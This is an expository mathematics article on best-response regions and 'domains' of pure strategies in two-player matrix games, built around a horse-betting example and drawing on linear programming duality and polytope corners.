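# Best-response domains in two-player games: which opponent supports make a pure strategy a best response

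## Games, mixed strategies and best responses

In game theory, a best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given what the player expects the opponent to do. Most introductions start with an expectation and find the best responses to it, but one can also start with a strategy and find which expectations make it a best response. For example, a bettor considering a bet on horse 1 in a three-horse race may want to know which views of the race would make that bet the best choice, and which horses someone with such a view must treat as possible winners.

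Nobody should bet on horse 1 while sure that it will lose. It is less obvious whether the bet can still be best for someone who gives all three horses a chance, or what happens when a broker offers the same horse at a smaller stake with a fee. *Computing the Equilibria of Bimatrix Games using Dominance Heuristics* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2006) calls the list of all the sets of opponent strategies that a player can consider possible while a given strategy is a best response the *domain* of that strategy.

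### The game as a matrix

In a two-player game in matrix form, player 1 chooses one of m rows and player 2 simultaneously chooses one of n columns, without seeing the other's choice. The entry A(i, j) of the m × n matrix A is player 1's payoff when player 1 chooses row i and player 2 chooses column j. A second m × n matrix, B, gives player 2's payoffs in the same way. Game theorists treat these payoffs as utilities, which means that a player facing uncertain outcomes wants the highest average payoff. Player 1's best responses depend only on A, since B affects only what player 2 would want to do.

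A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. If player 2 plays four columns with probabilities (0.7, 0, 0.3, 0), the support is columns 1 and 3. A pure strategy is also a mixed strategy, with only one member in its support.

Player 1 does not see player 2's mixed strategy and can only hold an opinion about it, so *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) calls the opponents' mixed strategies in this role *beliefs*. A belief q = (q₁, …, qₙ) gives each column a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. The support of q is the set of columns with positive probability, however small. It therefore shows which columns player 1 considers possible, but not how likely they are.

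With three columns, we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle. A belief at a corner assigns probability 1 to one column, a belief on an edge between two corners assigns positive probability to exactly two, and a belief in the interior assigns positive probability to all three. The three corners, three edges and one interior correspond to the seven possible supports. In general, n columns have 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports.

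Against a belief q, row i has the expected payoff

(Aq)ᵢ = A(i, 1)q₁ + A(i, 2)q₂ + … + A(i, n)qₙ,

the average of the entries in that row, weighted by the probabilities of the columns. Row i is a best response to q if no other row has a higher expected payoff. Ties count, so several rows can be best responses to the same belief.

### The betting game

The race fits this form, with the bettor as player 1 and the winning horse as the column. The horses receive no payoffs, so there is no matrix B, but player 1's arithmetic is the same whether chance or a rival picks the column.

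The bettor can stake one unit at even odds on any of the three horses, or pass. Two brokers also offer a half-unit stake on horse 1, which wins or loses 0.5 before fees. Broker A charges a flat fee of 0.1. Broker B charges 0.2, but only if horse 3 wins.

| Row | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bet 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
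| Broker A | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Broker B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

Suppose the bettor gives horse 1 a probability of 0.6, horse 2 a probability of 0.3 and horse 3 a probability of 0.1. Bet 1 then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2. The same calculation gives −0.4 for Bet 2, −0.8 for Bet 3, 0 for Pass, 0 for Broker A and 0.08 for Broker B, so Bet 1 is the only best response to this belief.

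Because the probabilities sum to 1, each row's expected payoff simplifies. For example, the expected payoff of Bet 1 is q₁ − q₂ − q₃ = q₁ − (1 − q₁) = 2q₁ − 1. The next table gives the formula for every row and its value at three beliefs.

| Row | Expected payoff | q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | q = (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 2q₁ − 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | 2q₂ − 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
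| Bet 3 | 2q₃ − 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broker A | q₁ − 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Broker B | q₁ − 0.5 − 0.2q₃ | 0.08 | −0.14 | 0 |

The beliefs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) both have all three horses in their support, yet Bet 1 is the best response to the first and Pass is the best response to the second. The support alone therefore does not determine which row is best, but we can ask whether a row is a best response to at least one belief with that support.

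An even mixture of Bet 1 and Pass strictly dominates Broker A, because it pays 0.1 more whichever horse wins. Broker A is therefore never a best response.

### When a mixture is a best response

Player 1 may mix too, and there are infinitely many mixtures to compare. A short result removes the difficulty: a mixed strategy is a best response to q exactly when every pure strategy in its support is a best response to q. The proof is the one that von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, gives. Let p be a mixed strategy of player 1, with probability pᵢ on row i, and let u be the highest expected payoff that any single row has against q. The expected payoff of p is the weighted average of the rows' payoffs, and since the weights pᵢ sum to 1, one can rewrite it:

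Σ pᵢ(Aq)ᵢ = u − Σ pᵢ(u − (Aq)ᵢ).

Each difference u − (Aq)ᵢ is at least zero because u is the maximum. No pᵢ is negative, so the sum on the right is also at least zero, and subtracting it from u cannot give more than u. The sum is zero exactly when the difference is zero for every row with positive probability, that is, when every such row is a best response.

At the belief (0.5, 0.5, 0), the rows Bet 1, Bet 2, Pass and Broker B all have an expected payoff of 0, the highest available, so any mixture of them is a best response. A mixture that puts a tenth of its weight on Broker A and the rest on these four rows has an expected payoff of −0.01 and is therefore not a best response. Mixing never raises player 1's payoff above what some pure strategy achieves against the same belief, so one can study best responses row by row.

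Equal payoffs alone do not make a mixture a best response. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), Bet 1 and Bet 2 both yield −0.2, but no mixture of them is a best response because Pass yields 0. In a small example of von Stengel's, player 1 has three rows with payoffs (3, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 6) against two columns. Row 1 is a best response when the second column has probability at most 1/3, row 2 when that probability is between 1/3 and 2/3, and row 3 when it is at least 2/3. Rows 1 and 3 have equal payoffs only at the belief (1/2, 1/2), where each yields 3 and row 2 yields 3.5. No belief therefore makes both rows best responses, so a mixture with exactly rows 1 and 3 in its support is never a best response.

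A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies, one for each player, that are best responses to each other. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy of either player has more pure best responses than it has strategies in its support. The betting game is degenerate because the belief (0.5, 0.5, 0) has two horses in its support and four pure best responses.

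### Linear programs and their duals

Checking whether a row is a best response to one given belief takes a few multiplications. Checking whether it is a best response to *some* belief means searching an infinite set, and here the shape of the conditions helps. Row x is a best response to q if, for every other row i,

(A(x, 1) − A(i, 1))q₁ + … + (A(x, n) − A(i, n))qₙ ≥ 0.

Comparing Bet 1 with Pass gives the condition q₁ − q₂ − q₃ ≥ 0, and comparing it with Broker B gives 0.5q₁ − 0.5q₂ − 0.3q₃ ≥ 0. Both conditions are linear in the probabilities because there are only two players. With three or more, as von Stengel points out, a row's expected payoff contains products of the different opponents' probabilities, so the inequalities are no longer linear.

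A linear program is the problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. Huiberts, in *Principles for Teaching Linear Programming*, recommends writing every linear program in the form "maximise c·z subject to Mz ≤ b", where z is the list of unknowns, c and b are lists of fixed numbers, and M is a fixed matrix with one row per constraint. Every linear program can be written this way, because multiplying an inequality by −1 reverses its direction and an equation is equivalent to a pair of opposite inequalities.

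A program with two variables fits on a sheet of paper. Maximise 3u + 2v subject to

u + v ≤ 4, 2u + v ≤ 6, u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0.

The points that satisfy all four constraints form a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4), where 3u + 2v equals 0, 9, 10 and 8, respectively. A linear quantity always reaches its maximum over such a bounded region at a corner, so the answer is 10, at u = 2 and v = 2. Some programs have no answer. Adding the constraint u ≥ 5 makes this program infeasible, because no point satisfies every constraint. Dropping the two upper limits instead lets 3u + 2v grow without bound.

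Adding the constraints u + v ≤ 4 and 2u + v ≤ 6 gives 3u + 2v ≤ 10, which proves, without checking corners, that no permitted point does better than 10. Other combinations give weaker bounds. For example, doubling 2u + v ≤ 6 and adding −u ≤ 0 gives 3u + 2v ≤ 12. Finding the combination with the smallest bound is itself a linear program, the *dual* of the original. Its unknowns are nonnegative multipliers w, one for each constraint. The left sides of the multiplied constraints must add up to the original objective c, and the dual minimizes the resulting bound w·b.

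No choice of multipliers can give a bound below the true maximum, because c·z = w·(Mz) ≤ w·b for every permitted z. By the duality theorem of linear programming, if the original program has a maximum, the dual has an equal minimum, so the best bound is exact. In the example, the best multipliers are 1 on both upper limits and 0 on the constraints u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0. An equation constraint, such as the one that makes probabilities sum to 1, may have a multiplier of either sign, because it combines the multipliers of two opposite inequalities.

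Multipliers can also prove that a linear program has no solution. With u ≥ 5 in the example, the constraints u + v ≤ 4, −u ≤ −5 and −v ≤ 0 add up to 0 ≤ −1, which is a contradiction. Every infeasible linear program has some combination of constraints that gives a contradiction of this kind. In a program about best responses, most of the constraints compare one row with each of the others. The multipliers on those constraints are weights on rows, and scaled to sum to 1 they form a mixed strategy of player 1, which is how strict dominance enters the subject.

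Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input size. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) traces this to Khachiyan's result on the ellipsoid method. The input size in that result includes the number of digits in the data, so longer numbers could require more arithmetic steps as well as making each step slower. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm could use a number of steps that depends only on the number of variables and constraints was a famous open problem until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released such an algorithm. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai, 2026) describes this result among others. For a linear program built from a game, the number of arithmetic steps can therefore depend only on m and n, not on the number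 of digits in the payoffs.

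## The domain of a pure strategy

For a fixed row x, the beliefs to which x is a best response form a set called the best-response region, P(x). Let Aₓ be row x of the matrix, so that Aₓ·q is the expected payoff (Aq)ₓ. A belief q belongs to P(x) if

Aₓ′·q ≤ Aₓ·q for every other row x′.

There are m − 1 such inequalities, one for each of the other rows. Since q is a probability vector, it also satisfies q₁ + … + qₙ = 1 and qⱼ ≥ 0 for every column j.

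All these conditions are linear, so P(x) is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. To see why, let q and r belong to P(x), and consider the belief tq + (1 − t)r, with t between 0 and 1. Any row's expected payoff against this belief is t times its payoff against q plus (1 − t) times its payoff against r. Row x does at least as well as x′ against both q and r, so it does at least as well against this belief. P(x) is also bounded, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Since it is bounded and defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, P(x) is a polytope. Inside a triangle of beliefs, it is a polygon, a segment or a single point, unless it is empty.

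### The regions of the betting game

The triangle has corner 1, where horse 1 is certain to win, at the top, and corners 2 and 3 at the bottom left and bottom right. A point's height above the bottom side shows q₁, from 0 on that side to 1 at the top. The beliefs with q₁ = 1/2 form a horizontal line halfway up, from the midpoint (1/2, 1/2, 0) of the left side to the midpoint (1/2, 0, 1/2) of the right side. The beliefs with q₂ = 1/2 and with q₃ = 1/2 form similar lines facing corners 2 and 3. The three lines cut the triangle into four equal smaller triangles, one at each corner and one upside down in the middle.

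Bet 1 has an expected payoff of 2q₁ − 1 and Pass has 0, so Bet 1 can be a best response only if q₁ ≥ 1/2. That condition is also enough. If horse 1 has a probability of at least 1/2, neither of the others can have more than 1/2, so Bet 2 and Bet 3 yield at most 0. Bet 1 beats Broker A by q₁ − 0.4, which is positive, and its lead over Broker B is q₁ − 0.5 + 0.2q₃, which is at least zero. P(Bet 1) is therefore the small triangle at the top, and by the same reasoning P(Bet 2) and P(Bet 3) are the small triangles at the other two corners. (For these two bets the brokers are no obstacle, because q₁ is then at most 1/2 and neither broker's offer has a positive expected payoff.)

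Pass is a best response when no bet has a positive expected payoff, that is, when no horse has a probability above 1/2. This region is the middle triangle, including its edges. On the edge it shares with the top triangle, Bet 1 and Pass both yield 0, so both are best responses.

To be a best response, Broker B must do at least as well as Pass, which requires q₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.2q₃, and at least as well as Bet 1, which requires q₁ ≤ 0.5 − 0.2q₃. Both hold only if q₃ = 0 and q₁ = 0.5, so P(Broker B) is the single belief (1/2, 1/2, 0), where the top, left and middle triangles meet. P(Broker A) is empty because an even mixture of Bet 1 and Pass strictly dominates Broker A.

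### From regions to supports

Aras and colleagues introduced domains as part of a method for finding every pair of supports that belongs to a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each row that player 1 uses is a best response to player 2's mixed strategy, so a natural start is to work out, for each row, all the mixed strategies to which it is a best response. There are usually infinitely many of these, but only finitely many supports. The domain of x is the set

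D(x) = {S ⊆ N : some belief q has support exactly S, and x is a best response to q}.

Each member of a row's domain is a set of columns, with no probabilities attached. A domain has at most 2ⁿ − 1 members, one for each possible support. Player 2's pure strategies also have domains, made up of sets of rows. Domains were meant to rule out many pairs of supports without testing each pair separately. An m × n game has (2ᵐ − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) pairs of supports, which is more than a million when each player has ten strategies.

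A support belongs to D(x) exactly when P(x) contains a point of the corresponding piece of the triangle, which is a corner, a side without its endpoints, or the interior. In a small game, one can find the domain by drawing P(x) and noting which pieces it intersects, but larger games need a linear program.

The top triangle contains corner 1, parts of the two sides that meet there, and part of the interior, but no point of the bottom side, where q₁ = 0. The domain of Bet 1 therefore consists of the four supports that include horse 1. The middle triangle contains no corner of the large triangle, since one horse has probability 1 at each corner. It touches each side at its midpoint and otherwise lies in the interior, so the domain of Pass consists of the three pairs and the triple. The single belief in P(Broker B) has support {1, 2}.

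| Row x | Region P(x) | Domain D(x) | Relevancy set R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | q₁ ≥ 1/2 | {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Bet 2 | q₂ ≥ 1/2 | {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Bet 3 | q₃ ≥ 1/2 | {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Pass | no qⱼ above 1/2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Broker A | empty | empty | empty |
| Broker B | only (1/2, 1/2, 0) | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |

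The last column shows the relevancy set R(x), which Aras and colleagues define as the set of columns that have positive probability in at least one belief to which x is a best response. R(x) is therefore the union of the supports in D(x). It is a much shorter list than D(x), with at most n entries, but it loses a lot of information. Bet 1 and Pass have the same relevancy set, although someone certain that horse 1 will win should choose Bet 1 and not Pass. Aras and colleagues also point out that when a row is a best response to some mixture of two columns but to neither column alone, the relevancy set does not show that the two columns have to occur together. In their experiments on randomly generated games with 7 to 11 strategies for each player, every relevancy set contained all of the opponent's strategies.

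### What a domain shows about a row

Pass is not a best response to any pure strategy, because when a horse is certain to win, betting on it yields 1 and Pass yields 0. Yet Pass is a best response over a quarter of the triangle, because each bet risks a loss that Pass avoids. *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* (Liu and Ziegler, 2026) contains a game with the same feature. Against three columns, the first row has payoffs (4, 0, 4), the second (3, 3, 3) and the third (0, 4, 0). The second row is not the best in any column, but it is a best response whenever the middle column has a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Its domain therefore consists of {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The support {1, 3} is missing because the middle column then has probability 0 and the first row yields 4 for certain.

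A support belongs to a strategy's domain if the strategy is a best response to *at least one* belief with that support, even if it isn't a best response to the others. This is how {1, 2, 3} can be in the domains of four rows of the betting game. The pair {1, 2} belongs to D(Pass) only because Pass is a best response to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Any other belief with this support gives one of the two horses a probability above 1/2, which makes betting on that horse better than passing.

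Hansen and Nie (2026), in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, use a game in which player 1's rows have payoffs (−1, 2, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The expected payoff of the first row is −q₁ + 2q₂ + q₃, which exceeds that of the third row by q₂ − q₁, so the first row is a best response only if q₂ ≥ q₁. This condition is also sufficient, because it implies q₁ ≤ 1/2, and the third row's payoff of 1 − q₁ is then at least the second row's payoff of q₁. Every belief with support {2, 3} satisfies the condition, because q₁ = 0. With support {1, 2}, only beliefs that give column 2 at least half the probability satisfy it, and with support {1, 3}, none do. The first row's domain therefore contains {2, 3} and {1, 2} but not {1, 3}, and it does not show that only some beliefs with support {1, 2} make the row a best response.

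A domain therefore does not determine its region. Suppose that the brokers leave and that the bet on horse 1 now wins one unit but loses nine. Its expected payoff is 10q₁ − 9, so it is a best response only when q₁ ≥ 0.9. The small triangle at the top shrinks from a quarter of the area to a hundredth. It still contains corner 1, parts of the two sides that meet there and part of the interior, so the domain is still the same four supports. The domain shows which columns a player must or may consider possible if a row is to be a best response, but the region is needed to find how likely those columns have to be.

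### Joint domains

A mixed strategy is a best response to a belief only if every row in its support is. A support S belongs to the joint domain of a set of rows if a single belief with support S makes every row in the set a best response.

The joint domain of two strategies can be smaller than the set of supports that their separate domains share. For example, the domains of Bet 1 and Bet 2 both contain {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. For both bets to be best responses to the same belief, q₁ and q₂ must each be at least 1/2. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the only such belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the joint domain contains only {1, 2}. The support {1, 2, 3} is in both separate domains because of different beliefs, such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for Bet 1 and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for Bet 2.

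Every support in the joint domain belongs to each separate domain, because the same belief makes each row a best response. Sometimes the joint domain also contains every support that the separate domains share. For example, Bet 1 and Pass are both best responses exactly where q₁ = 1/2, which is the edge between their triangles. That edge meets the left side, the right side and the interior of the large triangle, and these are the only supports that the two domains share.

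| Rows | Supports that their domains share | Joint domain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, Pass | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} |
| Bet 1, Broker B | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| Bet 1, Bet 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2} |
| Bet 2, Bet 3 | {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | {2, 3} |
| Bet 1, Bet 2, Bet 3 | {1, 2, 3} | empty |

The geometry behind the table holds in general. P(x) is the set of beliefs where Aₓ′·q ≤ Aₓ·q for every rival x′, and a rival is also a best response exactly where its inequality holds with equality. The beliefs at which two rows are both best responses therefore form a face of each region, meaning a part obtained by turning some of the inequalities into equations. In the triangle, this is an edge, a corner, or the whole region if the two payoffs are equal throughout it, as with Broker B. Hansen and Nie use this fact to treat all the regions and their faces as one structure,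 in which any two regions that meet do so in a common face. A domain does not record where the regions lie, so two domains can have many supports in common even if the regions touch only at a point or not at all.

Liu and Ziegler have a game with five rows and four columns in which the sets of beliefs that make rows 1 and 3 best responses do not touch. Row 1 pays (−1, −1, 2, 3), row 2 pays (−1, −1, 3, 2), row 3 pays (0, 0, 4, 0), row 4 pays (0, 0, 0, 4) and row 5 pays 2 in every column. Row 3 is a best response to any belief with q₃ ≥ 1/2 and q₄ ≤ 1/3, so its domain consists of all eight supports that contain column 3. Row 1 does at least as well as row 4 only if q₃ ≥ 1/3, and at least as well as row 2 only if q₄ ≥ q₃. Its domain consists of the four supports that contain both columns 3 and 4. For example, it is a best response to (0, 0, 0.4, 0.6), where it yields 2.6 and every other row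 yields at most 2.4. All four of these supports are also in the domain of row 3. But row 3 is a best response only if q₃ > q₄, and row 1 only if q₄ ≥ q₃, so their joint domain is empty.

Aras and colleagues overlook this difference when they combine rows. In their graph, whose points are sets of strategies, they link a set of rows to a support whenever the support lies in each row's domain. This links {Bet 1, Bet 2} to {1, 2, 3}, although no belief with all three horses in its support makes both bets best responses. For their purpose, the support must lie in the joint domain.

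In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) contrast two standards for judging a set of actions as reasonable. The weaker standard, on which rationalizability rests, lets each action be a best response to a different belief. The stronger one requires a single belief that makes all of them best responses. They show that replacing the weaker standard with the stronger, together with a condition on what happens when players discard implausible actions, narrows the prediction from rationalizable actions to the supports of Nash equilibria in almost all two-player games. They also use Weinstein's (2020) result that a set of actions meets the stronger standard exactly when it is the support of a mixed strategy that no other strategy strictly dominates. Each of the three bets is a best response to some belief, but together they do not meet the stronger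 standard, because mixing them equally pays −1/3 whichever horse wins, which is worse than passing.

The table also shows that a set of rows can have an empty joint domain even when every pair in it has a nonempty one. Any two of the three bets have a nonempty joint domain, but all three together do not, since q₁, q₂ and q₃ cannot all be at least 1/2. Liu and Ziegler collect all the sets of rows that are best responses to one belief, and they prove a rule that is useful for checking hand calculations. Among rows with nonempty regions, the number of single rows, minus the number of pairs that can be best responses together, plus the number of such triples, minus the number of such quadruples, and so on, is always 1. This is because the regions cover all the beliefs and any overlap between them is convex.

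The betting game without Broker A has five rows. At (1/2, 1/2, 0), the best responses are Bet 1, Bet 2, Pass and Broker B. At (1/2, 0, 1/2) they are Bet 1, Bet 3 and Pass, and at (0, 1/2, 1/2) they are Bet 2, Bet 3 and Pass. Every other set of rows with a nonempty joint domain is part of one of these three. Nine of the ten pairs have a nonempty joint domain (all but Bet 3 with Broker B), as do six triples and one quadruple. The alternating sum of the counts, starting with the five single rows, is 5 − 9 + 6 − 1 = 1.

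## Rules that every domain obeys

Three columns have seven possible supports, which form 2⁷ = 128 collections, counting the empty one. Only 61 of these can be the domain of a row in any game. For example, no row has a domain consisting of just {1} and {2}. If a row is a best response when horse 1 is certain to win and also when horse 2 is certain to win, it is a best response to every mixture of the two, so its domain must also contain {1, 2}.

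Each rule that separates possible domains from impossible ones comes with a proof, because the rules are derived here from the definition and standard facts about polytopes, not quoted from the literature on games.

### Unions of supports

If S and T belong to D(x), then so does their union S ∪ T. Let q and r be beliefs with supports S and T, respectively, that both make x a best response. P(x) is convex, so it contains the average (q + r)/2. Because probabilities are never negative, this average gives a column positive probability exactly when q or r does, so its support is S ∪ T.

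Pass is a best response to (1/2, 1/2, 0) and to (1/2, 0, 1/2). It is therefore also a best response to their average, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so {1, 2, 3} belongs to D(Pass). However, the intersection of two supports in a domain may not belong to that domain. D(Pass) contains {1, 2} and {2, 3} but not {2}. Adding or removing a single column can also produce a support outside the domain. For example, D(Broker B) contains {1, 2} but neither {1} nor {1, 2, 3}.

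Applying the union rule repeatedly shows that the union of all the supports in a nonempty domain is itself in the domain. This union is the relevancy set R(x), so every nonempty domain has a largest member, R(x). Under Aras and colleagues' definition, each column of R(x) may be included because of a different belief. The union rule shows that a single belief is enough for all of them.

Most beliefs in the region P(x) have this largest support. If column j is in R(x), the beliefs in P(x) with qⱼ = 0 form a lower-dimensional face of the region. Every other support in the domain therefore occurs only on the region's boundary. In the middle triangle, where Pass is a best response, the supports with two horses occur only at the three corners.

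This also explains why Aras and colleagues almost always found, in randomly generated games, that the relevancy set contained every column. Let v be row x's largest possible lead over its closest rival, that is, the maximum over all beliefs q of the smallest difference Aₓ·q − Aₓ′·q. If v is negative, the domain is empty. If v is positive, x keeps its lead when the belief moves slightly towards the uniform distribution, so some belief in P(x) gives every column positive probability. A nonempty relevancy set can therefore leave out a column only if v is 0, as it is for Broker B. Adding a constant to every entry of row x changes v by that constant, so if the payoffs come from a continuous distribution, v is exactly 0 with probability 0. In games with round numbers or built-in ties, like the betting game, v may be exactly 0.

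### Corners generate the domain

A corner of a polytope is a point that does not lie strictly between two other points of the polytope. Every polytope has finitely many corners, and each of its points is a weighted average of them. D(x) therefore consists of the supports of the corners of P(x) and all unions of those supports.

The support of each corner belongs to D(x), so by the union rule, every union of these supports does too. Conversely, let S be any member of D(x), and let q be a belief in P(x) with support S. Then q is a weighted average of corners with positive weights. A column has positive probability in q exactly when it has positive probability in at least one of these corners, so S is the union of their supports.

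The regions of the betting game have six different corners between them.

| Corner | Support | Pure best responses |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | {1} | Bet 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | {2} | Bet 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | {3} | Bet 3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | {1, 2} | Bet 1, Bet 2, Pass, Broker B |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | {1, 3} | Bet 1, Bet 3, Pass |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | {2, 3} | Bet 2, Bet 3, Pass |

Pass appears at the last three corners, whose supports are the three pairs. Their unions add {1, 2, 3}, so D(Pass) has four members. Bet 1 appears at the corners with supports {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and their unions also add only {1, 2, 3}. Broker B appears at one corner, so its domain has one member.

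The table gives joint domains in the same way, because each corner of a face shared by several regions is also a corner of each region. For example, Bet 1 and Pass appear together with {1, 2} and {1, 3}, so their joint domain also contains the union, {1, 2, 3}.

The same method works for player 2. In von Stengel's example, player 2's payoffs from the two columns are (3, 2) in row 1, (2, 4) in row 2 and (3, 0) in row 3. In terms of the probabilities of the three rows, the first column is a best response in a quadrilateral with corners (1, 0, 0), (2/3, 1/3, 0), (0, 3/5, 2/5) and (0, 0, 1). The supports of the corners are {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}, and their unions add {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The domain of the first column therefore contains every support except {2}.

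Different corners can have the same support, and some corners add nothing to the domain. In the game from Liu and Ziegler where the second row gives player 1 a payoff of 3 in every column, that row's region has corners (3/4, 1/4, 0), (1/4, 3/4, 0), (0, 3/4, 1/4) and (0, 1/4, 3/4). The first two have support {1, 2} and the last two have support {2, 3}, so the domain consists of these two sets and their union. In Hansen and Nie's example, player 2 gets 1 for choosing the column with the same number as player 1's row and 0 otherwise, so column 1 is a best response wherever row 1 is at least as likely as each of the others. That region has corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The last corner adds nothing to the domain because its support, {1, 2, 3}, is the union of {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The domain is therefore the same as that of Bet 1, although this region is a quadrilateral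 and Bet 1's is a triangle.

Corners reduce an infinite set of beliefs to a finite list, but the list can be long. The regions of an n × n game can have about 2.6ⁿ corners in total, according to *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026).

### How many columns a corner needs

At a corner of P(x), the number of columns in the support is at most the number of pure best responses. To prove this, let q be a corner with k columns in its support and b pure best responses, one of which is x, and suppose that k is greater than b. Look for a small change to the probabilities that meets two conditions:

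- It alters only the k columns in the support, and the alterations add up to zero.
- It keeps row x level with the other b − 1 best responses.

These conditions are b linear equations in k unknowns, all with zero on the right-hand side. Since k is greater than b, some nonzero change to the probabilities satisfies them. Adding a small enough multiple of this change to q, or subtracting it, gives a belief that is still in P(x), because the k positive probabilities stay positive, the tied rows stay tied, and the rows that were strictly worse than x stay worse. So q lies halfway between two other points of P(x) and is not a corner, which is a contradiction.

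In the betting game, corners with one horse in their support have one best response each, and those with two horses have three or four. Von Stengel labels each belief with its pure best responses and the columns it gives probability zero, and he proves that in a nondegenerate game no belief has more than n labels. By the bound above, a corner always has at least n. In a nondegenerate game, a corner therefore has exactly n labels, and its support has as many columns as there are best responses. The betting game is degenerate, because n is 3 and the corner (1/2, 1/2, 0) has five labels (four best responses and horse 3).

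A game with m rows has at most m best responses to any belief, so a row that is ever a best response is a best response to some belief on at most m columns, however many columns the game has. If the game has at least two rows, this bound drops to m − 1. Suppose we remove a rival row i. The region of x in the smaller game contains the original P(x). The lead of x over row i is linear in the probabilities, so it is largest at a corner of this region. The lead there is at least as large as at any belief in the original P(x), where it is never negative, so x is still a best response at that corner when row i is put back. Because the smaller game has m − 1 rows, the corner's support has at most m − 1 columns.

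If the race had a thousand horses and the bettor still had six options, any option that is best under some belief would also be best under a belief that at most five horses can win. For a game with m rows, the bound of m − 1 columns cannot be lowered in general. For example, in the three-row game with rows (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the first row is a best response only to (1/2, 1/2), which puts positive probability on two columns.

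The corner description and the size bound imply that the members of D(x) with at most m columns determine the whole domain, because every larger member is a union of them. The bound m cannot be lowered to m − 1. For example, against the single rival (1, −1), the row (0, 0) is a best response when q₂ ≥ q₁, so its domain is {{2}, {1, 2}}, and {1, 2} is not a union of smaller members.

### Every union-closed family is a domain

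A family of sets is union-closed if it contains the union of any two of its members. Every domain is a union-closed family of nonempty sets of columns. Conversely, every such family is the domain of a row in some game.

If F is empty, any strictly dominated row will do. Otherwise, the construction has three steps.

1. For each set S in F, take the belief that gives every column in S the same probability and all other columns zero. Let K be the convex hull of these beliefs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The support of a point in K is a union of members of F, so it belongs to F. Conversely, each S in F is the support of its own uniform belief. The supports that occur in K are therefore exactly the members of F.
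2. K is a polytope, so one can describe it within the set of beliefs by finitely many inequalities of the form a·q ≤ b, where a is a list of n numbers and b is a single number. Because the probabilities sum to 1, subtracting b from every entry of a gives a list c for which the inequality becomes c·q ≤ 0.
3. Let x be a row of zeros, and add each list c to the game as a rival row. Row x always yields 0 and a rival yields c·q, so x is a best response exactly when c·q ≤ 0 for every c. This means that P(x) = K and D(x) = F.

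For example, let F consist of {1}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The first two uniform beliefs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). The uniform belief on {1, 2, 3} lies on the segment between them, so K is that segment, which is the set of beliefs with q₂ = q₃. The inequalities q₂ − q₃ ≤ 0 and q₃ − q₂ ≤ 0 describe K and give the rivals (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1). These are the two sides of a bet between horses 2 and 3 that is called off if horse 1 wins. Declining both sides is a best response only for someone who thinks horses 2 and 3 are equally likely to win. Such a person can be sure of horse 1, rule it out, or consider all three horses possible, which gives the three supports in F.

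Any belief with support S can represent S in the construction, so uniform beliefs are only a convenience. For example, if F consists of {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, one can represent {1, 2, 3} by the belief (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which lies halfway between the uniform beliefs on the two pairs. K is then the segment where q₁ = 1/2. For the inequality q₁ ≤ 1/2, subtracting 1/2 from each entry of (1, 0, 0) makes the right side zero and gives the rival (1/2, −1/2, −1/2), which is Bet 1 at half the stake. The opposite inequality gives the other side of that bet, (−1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

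Many different regions, and so many different games, produce the same domain because the choice of beliefs is free. For example, multiplying all the payoffs in one column by a positive number leaves the domain unchanged.

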